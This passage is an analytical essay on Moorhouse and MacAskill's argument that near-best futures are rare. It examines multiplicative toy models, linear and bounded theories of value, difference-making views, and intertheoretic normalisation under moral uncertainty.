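The last main flaw concerns who owns space. The first wave of settlement might capture essentially all the resources there will ever be, because a settled solar system may be easier to defend than to seize. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to reach resources keeps them indefinitely. A tiny group with little moral diversity might then control nearly everything. Giving everyone alive an equal share sounds fairer, but if trade were limited, much of space would go to people who had no use for it or planned to use it harmfully.

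An easygoing liberal may not care who owns distant galaxies as long as people are content. But some environmentalists, and some people who put preventing suffering first, would object to widespread settlement however ownership was decided, and would rather keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. Anyone who thinks a planet full of flourishing lives is better than a barren one would see that reserve as a catastrophe.

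Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possibilities. A society might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. Its people might live nearly identical lives when variety matters. Or it might tolerate some suffering out of respect for autonomy when suffering should weigh far more.

They also mention impatience, and here the numbers can get very large. Suppose that in 2100 a society can make the next year better by one unit, at the cost of making every year from 2300 onwards worse by half a unit, for a million years. If it discounts each successive year by 2 per cent, those losses come to only about 0.44 units and the choice looks good. Without discounting they come to almost 500,000. (In their own version the losses start in 2250. At 2 per cent those add up to about 1.2 units, so even the impatient society should turn the offer down. Starting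 later fixes the example.)

### Why one flaw might be enough

A long list of possible flaws makes the future's value low only if each flaw removes much of that value. If value adds up across a dozen equally important dimensions, failing completely on one loses a twelfth of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the dimensions may multiply instead. They give an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because of the single score of 0.03.

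One toy model treats the value of the future as the product of *N* independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy, diversity and how well society treats digital beings. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages one half. Because the factors are independent, the average value of the future is (½)*ᴺ*.

With five factors, that average is 1/32, or about 0.03. The 75th percentile is 0.034, so three quarters of futures fall below that. The 99.9th percentile, which they use as the best feasible future in this model, is about 0.48. To find how many futures count as mostly great, we need the chance that the product of five factors is greater than some number *x*:

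P(product > *x*) = 1 − *x*(1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *x*

Half of 0.48 is 0.24, so *t* is about 1.43 and the bracket is about 4.10. The chance of a mostly great future is therefore 1 − 0.24 × 4.10, or roughly 1.5 per cent. If the top is set at the 99.99th percentile, the usual benchmark, it is about 0.64, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures are mostly great. The average future is worth 5 to 7 per cent of the top, depending on the percentile, so MacAskill's estimate of *F* fits well with a five-factor world.

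A future with only a few per cent of the best feasible value could still be far better than today's world, and its joy and freedom would be real. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that such low numbers can misleadingly suggest a barren or hollow future.

Now suppose value is the average of the same five factors. The typical future scores 0.5 and the top future about 0.87, so the typical one is worth more than half of the best. About 69 per cent of futures count as mostly great, up from 1.5 per cent. Only the rule for combining the factors has changed, so the earlier low numbers come from multiplying them.

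The case for treating value as a product of many factors rests mostly on analogies. Wealth is spread roughly as it would be if many factors multiplied together, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that her wellbeing may be closer to that of a typical person than to that of the luckiest people. That seems right, but it supports a milder conclusion. Most people would say the condition had made her life much worse without making it nearly worthless, whereas in the toy model a score close to zero on one factor removes almost all the value.

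### Changing the assumptions

The table shows what happens to the model under other assumptions. In each row, the top is the 99.9th percentile under that row's assumptions.

| How value depends on the factors | Average future, as a share of the top | Futures worth more than half of the top |
|---|---|---|
| Product of 2 independent factors | 26% | 17% |
| Product of 5 independent factors | 6.5% | 1.5% |
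| Product of 10 independent factors | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Product of 5, none able to fall below 0.5 | 34% | 14% |
| Product of 5 that rise and fall together | 17% | 13% |
| Average of 5 independent factors | 58% | 69% |

The conclusion that most futures fall short is reasonably robust as long as the factors multiply. Even if no factor can fall below half its maximum, about six futures in seven are not mostly great. The size of the shortfall varies much more, with the average future worth between 2 and 34 per cent of the maximum.

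One problem is that nobody knows how many factors there are, or even how to count them. Population size and length of life could count as one factor or two. Counting one factor as two cuts the average product in half, even though the world described is the same.

The catalogue of flaws also overstates the number, because it pools the complaints of people who disagree with each other. A hedonist who holds the total view cares about scale and about the treatment of any digital beings that can feel. She doesn't mind if all the lives are identical, and she minds inequality only when it makes people less happy. On her view the future might depend on three or four factors, even though the full catalogue has more than a dozen. The relevant number is how many ways there are to fail by the standards of one moral view. (Some views may be demanding for a different reason, which is that they value every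 extra galaxy as much as the last.)

At the other extreme, somebody who counted hundreds of independent factors could conclude that the future is worth almost nothing by default, and that improving it is astronomically more important than surviving. With 200 factors, the average product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. But the scale then stops making sense. The 99.99th-percentile future, which is supposed to be the best feasible one, is worth only about 10⁻⁶⁶, so the average future is worth hundreds of thousands of times as much. OscarD, a reader of MacAskill and finm's summary, asked whether something important might happen in the last 0.01 per cent. With enough factors it does, because nearly all the expected value lies in futures far rarer than one in ten thousand.

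The practical case for trying to improve the future is also weaker if its value depends on a very large number of factors. In a comment on the same summary, Carl Shulman pointed out that if value is that fragile, many factors will still be wrong whatever you fix. You might make the future ten times better and still be many orders of magnitude short of the best. He thought far more was at stake in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth reliably get things right, and the job is to stop something like a permanent, capricious dictatorship from disrupting them.

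MacAskill agreed for 100 factors, but perhaps not for five. He added that one could also target worlds where all but one of the factors are already right. In the toy model, completely fixing one factor always doubles the expected value. With 100 factors, that raises it only from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹, but if every other factor is already perfect, it rises from 0.5 to 1.

The assumption of independence matters. The factors might share a cause, since a wise and open society would probably make better decisions about both digital beings and space than a foolish one. MacAskill notes that if all five factors rise and fall together, the expected product goes from 1/32 to 1/6, even though no factor's average has improved. Even if the factors are independent, spreading an improvement across them helps more than concentrating it in one. Raising one average from 0.5 to 1 brings the expected product to 0.0625,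 while raising all five from 0.5 to 0.6 brings it to 0.078. This favours work that helps with many problems at once, such as improving how societies make decisions.

The toy model also provides an uncomfortable argument for centralised power. A single ruler who made every important decision would make the factors correlated. That ruler could average only 0.36 on each factor, against 0.5 for separate decision-makers, and still produce as much expected value. MacAskill calls this argument intriguing, but he is wary of acting on it because of centralised power's terrible record. The toy model isn't a good reason to disregard that record. A ruler who can ruin everything at once might also produce a future much worse than zero, which the model doesn't allow.

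That omission is serious because *F* can be negative. To fix it, suffering would need to be subtracted separately. Letting each factor run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1 wouldn't work, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive value. As it stands, the toy model is best read as describing how good futures fall short.

The model is also limited to futures in which nobody tries very hard to bring about the best outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns against concluding from it that great futures are unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

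### Is it enough that people are free and rich?

An easygoing liberal can reject the multiplication. On this view, most items in the catalogue aren't flaws, because people in common-sense utopia have chosen how to live and harm nobody. They are free to choose short lives, a small population or odd pleasures.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of Forethought's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested that what humans truly want is roughly for all sentient beings to get to do what they want. But he then pictured a universe packed with computers simulating minds that each live in their own fantasy realm. By that standard, a hundred billion contented people would be only a tiny start. His view is permissive about what people choose, but extremely demanding about how many of them there should be and whether digital minds are free.

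In his discussion thread, Moorhouse described a more modest person who needs only her own "neck of the woods" to be as she wants it and the rest of the future to contain nothing morally repugnant. She could be satisfied with common-sense utopia. He thinks such views are less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main answer to the easygoing liberal is psychological. People often feel that life would be nearly perfect if only they had some particular thing, then get it and want something else. A farmer in 1600 might have thought that a full larder and children who survived infancy would make life close to ideal. Many people now have both and could easily name a dozen things they still lack. If we got used to living in common-sense utopia, we might likewise see vast room for improvement, even while admitting that it was much better than the old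 world. Since this could happen repeatedly, a near-best future is probably further away than it looks.

They add that people won't always feel discontented when something is wrong. Hardly anyone today feels that society is worse for having too few people, even if more people would have been glad to exist. Future people might also redesign their own preferences, or their children's, and end up delighted with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible.

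But the treadmill undermines later judgements as much as earlier ones. If people always find something missing after they get what they wanted, that may also be a quirk of human psychology, and so poor evidence of how much better the best feasible future would be. An easygoing liberal could fairly say that the dissatisfied citizens of utopia are spoiled. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it is very hard to reason clearly about the value of the future, and that they haven't ruled out views on which eutopia is easy to reach.

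## Which theories of value make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a more systematic argument that doesn't depend on multiplying factors. They sort moral theories by how a future's value grows with the resources its people control, then check whether, on each theory, an ordinary good future could come close to the best feasible one. They call a theory "fussy" if fewer than roughly 1 per cent of likely futures count as mostly great on it, and "easygoing" if many do. The likely futures are those in which humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

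"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that nearly every plausible theory is fussy, but the reasons differ a lot between theories, and some of the reasons are much better than others.

### Linear views

On a linear view, using twice the resources equally well produces twice the value. The total view is the standard example. Each region of space contributes value separately, so a galaxy of happy people adds the same amount whether or not a billion other such galaxies exist.

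This means that a civilisation that stays small loses most of the value it could have achieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth as much as a future that used all of those galaxies equally well, assuming nobody else put the rest to good use.

On a linear view, the value of a future is roughly the share of resources people use multiplied by how good their average use is compared with the best one, so spreading everywhere isn't enough either. A civilisation that settles 80 per cent of the galaxies and uses them 60 per cent as well as possible scores 0.48, just below the 0.5 needed for a mostly great future. Strictly, half the resources would be enough if people used them perfectly, though Moorhouse and MacAskill write that almost all of them have to be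 used.

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the complication that a utilitarian might care most about the chance of creating infinite value, or about bargaining with civilisations elsewhere in the universe. She would try the most promising routes first, so each addition to her resources would matter less than the last. They argue that a near-best future for her would still have to be organised around something very specific and unusual, which seems right.

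### How unequal are the uses of resources?

A linear view is much less demanding if most decent uses of a galaxy are about equally good. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think value per unit of resource is fat-tailed, meaning a few uses are enormously better than the rest.

If the values of the likely uses follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the top use, taken as the 99.9th percentile, is worth about 16. In that case, 83 per cent of uses are worth more than half as much as the top one. If instead the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the top use is about 22 times as good as the median one, and fewer than 1 per cent of uses reach half its value. A civilisation that spread its resources evenly across all the uses would then get only about 7.5 per cent of the value it would get by putting them all into the top one.

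Fat tails are common elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. But none of these is valuable in itself, and the argument depends on goods that are. They rely mainly on subjective experience for those. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating.

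They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), reported in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. In 2019 the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. After removing 13 likely bots or joke entries, they had 97 respondents, who described their most intense and second most intense pleasures and pains and estimated how many times stronger the top one was. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. If the steps further down were as large, seven of them would span a factor of more than 100. The researchers also simulated people whose experiences followed either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The lognormal simulation matched the answers better at nearly every point.

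I wouldn't put much weight on this.

The same people also rated each experience from 0 to 10, and for 88 per cent of the pleasures the stated ratio was higher than the ratio of the two scores. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the top of the 0–10 scale covers a wide range of intensity. But respondents may equally have used "twice as intense" loosely to mean "clearly more intense". The simulations compared one version of each distribution, with everything rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they tested the shape of the spread and not its size. The researchers call the support tentative.

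The survey also doesn't test the claim directly, because it asked about the intensity of remembered human experiences. Nobody has data on how much value a future civilisation could get from a given amount of energy or matter. At most, the survey gives some reason to think that experiences can be more intense than everyday life suggests.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have two arguments that don't depend on psychology. The first is that there are astronomically many possible uses of resources and most are worthless, so the best is probably far better than nearly all the others. That is true of possible uses, but fussiness depends on the likely ones, and nobody would deliberately choose an obviously worthless use. The second is that if you are unsure whether the distribution of value is fat-tailed, your expected distribution is fat-tailed. This works only if you are uncertain about how unequal the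 uses are, not about how good they are overall. Suppose you think it equally likely that every decent use is worth 1 or that every decent use is worth 1,000. The possible values cover a huge range, but in either case all decent uses are equally good, so the target isn't narrow.

If you accept a linear view of value, there is a strong case that a near-best future requires using most of the accessible universe. It is plausible that those resources must also be used in a very particular way, but the case for this rests mostly on judgement.

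### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Linear views have the unattractive implication that a tiny chance of a near-best future can be better than a guaranteed utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia around our Sun with a gamble that gives a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so on a linear view, even if common-sense utopia is the best possible use of one star, it has only about 10⁻²² of the value of the best future. The gamble is worth roughly 10⁻⁵ of that value, which is 10¹⁷ times as much as the guarantee. Many people would take this implication as a reason to think value has a ceiling.

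A simple bounded view uses the formula

*v*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*)

where *x* is the amount of good in the universe, measured in common-sense utopias around one star. The first unit brings the value to 0.5, and no number of units can bring it to 1. Suppose humanity could create at most 1,000 units in a universe with nothing else of value. The first unit alone would then achieve just over half of what all 1,000 could, so common-sense utopia would be mostly great.

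If alien civilisations have already created a million units, humanity's first unit adds only about a thousandth of what all 1,000 of its units would add, as on a linear view. The curve still has a ceiling, but humanity's units cover such a short stretch of it that the stretch is almost straight. Moorhouse and MacAskill think our universe is like this, because on leading cosmological theories it is vastly larger than the part we can see and very probably contains a great many other civilisations. So a theory that caps the total value of the universe is fussy.

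This result depends on the shape of the curve. With a different bounded formula, *v*(*x*) = 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, humanity's first unit achieves about 63 per cent of what 1,000 units would, however many aliens there are. The aliens' million units shrink each of humanity's possible gains by the same proportion, so they don't change how those gains compare with each other. A theory can therefore cap the value of the whole universe and still be easygoing.

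This view has a serious problem of its own, though, because it would make it hard not to hope for extinction. If humanity made the universe worse by ten units, that future would score about −22,000, so a 1-in-20,000 chance of it would outweigh a guarantee of the best feasible future.

### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Someone who likes the first formula can avoid the problem of aliens by applying it only to what humanity adds, which gives a "difference-making" view. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, the value of what we do inside the bubble doesn't depend on how many others there are. If the ceiling on that value is low enough, a common-sense utopia can get close to it.

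The problem is that a person can then prefer a plan that is worse for the universe in a very strong sense. One plan *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of total value, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and a better chance for at least one level. It is very hard to see how someone who wants the universe to go well could prefer the dominated plan.

Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Humanity has two plans.

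| | Rest of universe has 0 | Rest of universe has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan adds | 10 (total 10) | 10 (total 20) |
| Uneven plan adds | 21 (total 21) | 1 (total 11) |

The steady plan gives even chances of a total of 10 or 20. The uneven plan gives even chances of 11 or 21, so it dominates. But suppose the value humanity adds counts only up to 12 units. The steady plan then scores 10 for certain, while the uneven plan averages 6.5, so the difference-making view favours the steady plan.

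In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) develop this objection for individuals, such as donors who would rather be sure of doing some good than take a risk on doing more. They show that aversion to risk in one's own impact can violate stochastic dominance, and that it can make the outcome worse overall when many people act on it together. In one of their simpler cases, which involves no uncertainty, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is mild, he saves two people and one dies, and if it is severe, he saves six and fourteen die. Someone who cares above all about the size of his own impact will hope for the severe landslide.

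Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences can't come from pure benevolence, and leave open whether the preferences are wrong. That question matters less here, because a scale for the value of futures is supposed to represent what a benevolent observer would hope for. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the objection to ceilings on humanity's impact, because a ceiling is one form of risk aversion.

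It may be possible to repair difference-making views. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post, proposes sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome occurs in which state of the world. In the example above, doing nothing gives totals of 0 and 10. The steady plan beats that by 10 at each rank and the uneven plan beats it by 11, so the uneven plan wins, as it should. The post also proposes no longer treating inaction as the special baseline. The drawback of most versions of this proposal is that the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available.

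### Adding up goods and bads

Difference-making views with a low ceiling also need a way to value futures that contain both happiness and suffering. One method, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call separate aggregation, is to add up the goods and apply the ceiling, do the same for the bads, then combine the results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the ceiling to what remains.

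Their example compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. To calculate their values, we can extend the formula to negative numbers as *v*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which gives equal weight to a unit of bad and a unit of good.

- Separately, the first future scores *v*(10) + *v*(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41. The second scores *v*(5) = 0.83, so it is better.
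- Jointly, the first future scores *v*(10 − 1) = *v*(9) = 0.90. The second still scores 0.83, so now it is worse.

The gap becomes enormous at the scale of the cosmos. The next table gives the value of five futures under each method, and on a linear view for comparison. It assumes that every happy star is as good as a star can be, which sets aside fat tails.

| Future | Linear | Separate | Joint |
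|---|---|---|---|
| One happy star, no suffering | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of all reachable stars happy, no suffering | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| All stars happy except for one star's worth of suffering | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All stars happy, but a millionth part of each is suffering | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A million galaxies of happiness, a million of suffering, and one happy star | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

(The figures are rounded.)

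The third row is Moorhouse and MacAskill's reason for calling separate aggregation fussy. One part in 10²² of the civilisation goes badly, and that alone brings it down to the edge of being mostly great. As a share of the world's current wealth of about $400 trillion, it would come to about four millionths of a cent. (Their footnote says less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which is true of a dollar.)

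Putting a floor on how bad suffering can make a world creates another problem. Once a world is close to the floor, extra suffering barely lowers its value, so on this view it could be good to add a vast amount of misery for the sake of a little happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that a separate view without a floor may be the least implausible kind of bounded view. But if each bad star keeps subtracting half a point, two bad stars out of 10²² make the future no better than extinction.

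I find the fourth row even harder to accept. A society around a single star, with one part suffering in a million, is worth almost exactly 0.5. It resembles a common-sense utopia, in which suffering is very low but not zero. If that society is copied to every star, the total value falls to zero, because happiness reaches its ceiling long before suffering does. Without a floor, the result is much worse than extinction. If this is the least implausible bounded view, then bounded views are not very plausible.

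Joint aggregation avoids all this. A future can contain a good deal of suffering and still be mostly great, so the view is easygoing. But it fails on the last row, where the two million galaxies cancel out and the one happy star makes the whole future worth 0.5. Replacing that star with an unhappy one makes the future worth −0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping", and it seems absurd that one star could decide whether such a future is good.

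Joint views without a floor also tend to favour extinction. At half a point per star, a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of a single galaxy of misery would outweigh a guarantee of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill note an exception if aliens would probably settle our part of the universe in our absence and do a worse job than we would.

### Are easygoing views really so rare?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the easygoing view as a small part of the range of possible views, because it has four requirements that each rule out some theories. It must set an upper limit on value, the limit must be low, the limit must apply to the difference humanity makes, and goods and bads must be added jointly.

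The number of theories in a category is not evidence of how likely any of them is to be true. Splitting linear views into fifty kinds, according to what they count as wellbeing, wouldn't make linearity more credible. Someone who is 50 per cent confident in the easygoing view, and divides the rest among four fussy ones, should think the target has a 50 per cent chance of being narrow, though how she should then act is a harder problem. The argument depends mainly on the objections to the easygoing view, which have to be weighed against the objections to its rivals. A linear view ranks some gambles that almost certainly end in extinction above a guaranteed paradise for a hundred billion people. I don't think that is obviously easier to accept than scale tipping.

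The slice is also wider than they suggest. They argue that a low ceiling makes a separate view extremely sensitive to tiny amounts of suffering, while a high one makes it practically linear, but there are many possible ceilings in between. Suppose value reaches half its ceiling when humanity has 1 per cent of the good it could get from all reachable resources, perfectly used. A civilisation that settles everywhere, achieves 7.5 per cent of the good its resources allow, and contains suffering as bad as the good that half a per cent of those resources could produce would still score about 55 per cent of the ceiling, even with separate aggregation. On this view, common-sense utopia around one star is still nearly worthless, but a civilisation that spreads widely can be very inefficient, contain a lot of suffering, and still be mostly great.

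Moorhouse and MacAskill object that higher ceilings on value seem unmotivated, since they no longer fit our intuitions about common-sense utopia. That is a fair objection, but a ceiling chosen to fit how people feel about one star is almost as arbitrary.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also leave out views on which value grows more and more slowly without reaching a ceiling. These, they say, share most of the problems of bounded views while still giving too much weight to tiny chances of huge amounts of value. That may be true, but on such views a future can achieve much of the possible value at a small fraction of the possible scale. If value grows with the logarithm of the good humanity creates, measured in happy stars, then one well-used galaxy out of 20 billion already provides about 53 per cent of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill also dismiss views on which value grows faster than resources.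 They seem right to do so, because on those views it could be worth a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner.

A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, who leans towards hedonistic utilitarianism, doubted that anyone should steer towards a near-best future but agreed that most plausible theories place it in a very narrow region. We would expect someone with a linear view to agree, but it is less clear that people with other views should.

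### The theories left out

This analysis covers only theories that satisfy the four conditions behind the gamble test, and those conditions exclude some of the theories that most naturally support an easygoing view.

Person-affecting views are one example. They hold, roughly, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, so it isn't a loss when happy people never come into existence, and 20 billion empty galaxies needn't be a tragedy. But suppose we could leave the world as it is, or add a person, Ann, with a wellbeing of either 5 or 10. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both worlds with Ann are as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. Yet the world where her wellbeing is 10 is clearly better for her. To avoid the contradiction, a defender can say that the worlds with and without Ann aren't comparable, which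 violates completeness, or can give up transitivity. Either way, the view is excluded before the theories are sorted.

Some person-affecting views do fit the scale. If only the people alive now count, the usual formulas work, and leaving galaxies unused loses no value unless using them would have improved those people's lives. Whether common-sense utopia is near-best then depends on how much better their lives could be than the wonderfully happy ones it would give them. Moorhouse and MacAskill's classification doesn't cover this case.

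Other theories allow incomparability more widely. Someone might think that common-sense utopia is neither better nor worse than any gamble that gives between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of the best feasible future. Its value would then be a range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the theory would be neither fussy nor easygoing about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call for further work on how much incomparability there might be and what it would mean for their argument. They also set aside theories that reject impartial goodness, under which it isn't meaningful to ask how large the target is.

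Moorhouse and MacAskill keep all four conditions and give up their own intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than the gamble. Someone more confident in that intuition than in independence or completeness could instead keep the intuition and give up one of the conditions. Both arguments are valid. It is hard to say whether to give up the intuition or a condition, because the conditions look obvious in the abstract and the intuition looks obvious when you imagine the people living in that utopia.

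## Choosing between safe and ambitious options when the right morality is unknown

Someone who has weighed all these theories of value may still have to act without knowing which is right, and the theories can imply opposite choices. A plan that almost guarantees a common-sense utopia is excellent if value has a low upper limit, but nearly worthless if every extra galaxy adds as much value as the last.

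The obvious approach treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. For each option, you multiply its value on each theory by your credence in that theory (how likely you think it is to be true), then add up the results. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The sum makes sense only if all the theories measure value in the same unit.

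### Why there is no ready-made unit

The gamble test gives each theory its own scale. If you multiply all of one theory's values by 1,000, it still ranks every gamble the same way, but it counts for 1,000 times as much in the sum. The theory itself doesn't determine which set of numbers to use.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the problem with a change that halves average wellbeing but quadruples the population. Refusing the change is wrong on total utilitarianism, because total wellbeing would double, but making it is wrong on average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average wellbeing. Neither theory determines whether making the change is more wrong on the average theory than refusing it is on the total theory, and several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons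 are never possible.

One way to compare value across moral theories is to set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for each theory. This assumes that the difference in value between those two outcomes is equally large on every theory, which may be false.

### Three theories and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of unit matters by imagining someone who divides her credence equally between three versions of utilitarianism. The unbounded theory has no limit on how good or bad a future can be. The ceiling-only theory limits the good but not the bad, and the ceiling-and-floor theory limits both. They give four outcomes these illustrative values:

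| Outcome | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

She has to choose between a safe option and an ambitious one:

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
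| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

In these scores, a near-best future is worth 1 and dystopia is the worst feasible future. The safe option is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.05, on the unbounded theory, and 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 on both the ceiling-and-floor theory and the ceiling-only theory. The ambitious option is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on the unbounded and ceiling-and-floor theories, and 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −999.3 on the ceiling-only theory.

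| Option | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ambitious | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −332.7 |

With extinction set at 0 and the best future at 1, the safe option wins easily, and the ambitious one scores −332.7, far worse than extinction. Almost all of that score comes from one cell of the table. Even if she gave only 1/5,000 of her credence to the ceiling-only theory and split the rest equally between the other two, the safe option would still win.

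### Fixing the scale by the extremes

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider setting the scale with two other pairs of extreme outcomes. Given the numbers above, both reverse the ranking. If the distance between extinction and the worst feasible future is the same under each theory, the ceiling-only theory's values shrink by a factor of 10,000, and the ambitious option wins, 0.37 to 0.27. If the distance from the worst future to the best is the same instead, the ambitious option wins, 0.17 to 0.14.

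Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods because each depends on how big the universe happens to be. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If a project would create a fixed number of happy lives, this discovery makes its share of the best feasible future a billion times smaller on the unbounded theory, but hardly changes it on a theory with a low ceiling. Anyone who had fixed the scale by the best future would therefore have had to give the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its previous weight when judging such projects.

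This is a good objection, although it barely affects the unbounded theory's scores in the example, where common-sense utopia adds only 0.00009 to the value of the safe option. The same scale has to work for other decisions too, because switching scales between decisions can lead to preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for a scale on which theories with equal credence get, in some sense, equal influence over decisions. They argue that giving every theory the same values for its best and worst outcomes fails this test. Suppose Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories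 are scaled to the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie would then have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively prefer variance normalisation, which rescales every theory to have the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average. The method divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. When they apply it to the two options, the safe one comes out slightly ahead.

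I wouldn't read much into that near-tie, because calculating a spread requires assuming how likely each outcome is in general, before considering the options at hand. If you give 10 per cent to the best future, 50 per cent to common-sense utopia, 1 per cent to the worst future and the rest to extinction, the ambitious option scores 0.75 and the safe option 0.64. If you cut the worst future to 0.1 per cent and add the difference to extinction, the safe option scores 0.67 and the ambitious option 0.09. The ambitious option has a 10 per cent chance of dystopia in both cases. Making the worst future rarer in general reduces the spread on the ceiling-only theory, so the rescaling magnifies that theory's values. It seems odd that being more optimistic about the world makes the ambitious option look so much worse.

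Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want these background probabilities to stay fixed as people learn more, which protects the method from surprises about the size of the universe. They admit that the method would be hard to use, but their aim is to define which choices are correct, not to give a practical procedure. A collaborator on the project wrote in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

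It isn't obvious that theories deserve an equal say, either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If more is at stake on one theory than on another, a scale that doesn't reflect this is wrong.

### Comparing the theories in pairs

The other approach is to find judgements that two theories share. On both the unbounded theory and the ceiling-only theory, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think it plausible that the two theories agree on how bad suffering is. The ceiling-only and ceiling-and-floor theories agree about all choices between good futures, so they plausibly agree on the distance from zero to the ceiling. Both comparisons include the ceiling-only theory, so together they put all three theories on one scale.

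In the table, this means multiplying the unbounded theory's values by 10,000, so that the worst future is worth −10,000 on both theories with no lower limit. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded theory and 1 on the other two. The safe option averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on the others, so the theories assign similar values to modest futures and very different values to vast ones, which seems a natural way to describe the dispute.

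In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney sensibly proposes limiting pairwise comparisons to theories that share strong enough principles. The method works fairly well for three kinds of utilitarianism, but linking any of them to a theory built around rights or duties would be much harder.

Under both variance normalisation and the pairwise method, the unbounded theory has more at stake between extinction and the best future than the other theories do. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore tentatively conclude that when every option is better than extinction, the unbounded theory should tend to determine the decision, which makes the fair ways of handling moral uncertainty fussy themselves. They also tentatively conclude that the choice of method can change which option is best, because some methods are sensitive to both extremes and others mostly to the downside.

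In a footnote, they raise a problem for the first conclusion. Before we knew what the universe was like, the unbounded theory would have implied that its influence was most valuable in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. A method that gives the theory its influence in those worlds should give it very little in ours.

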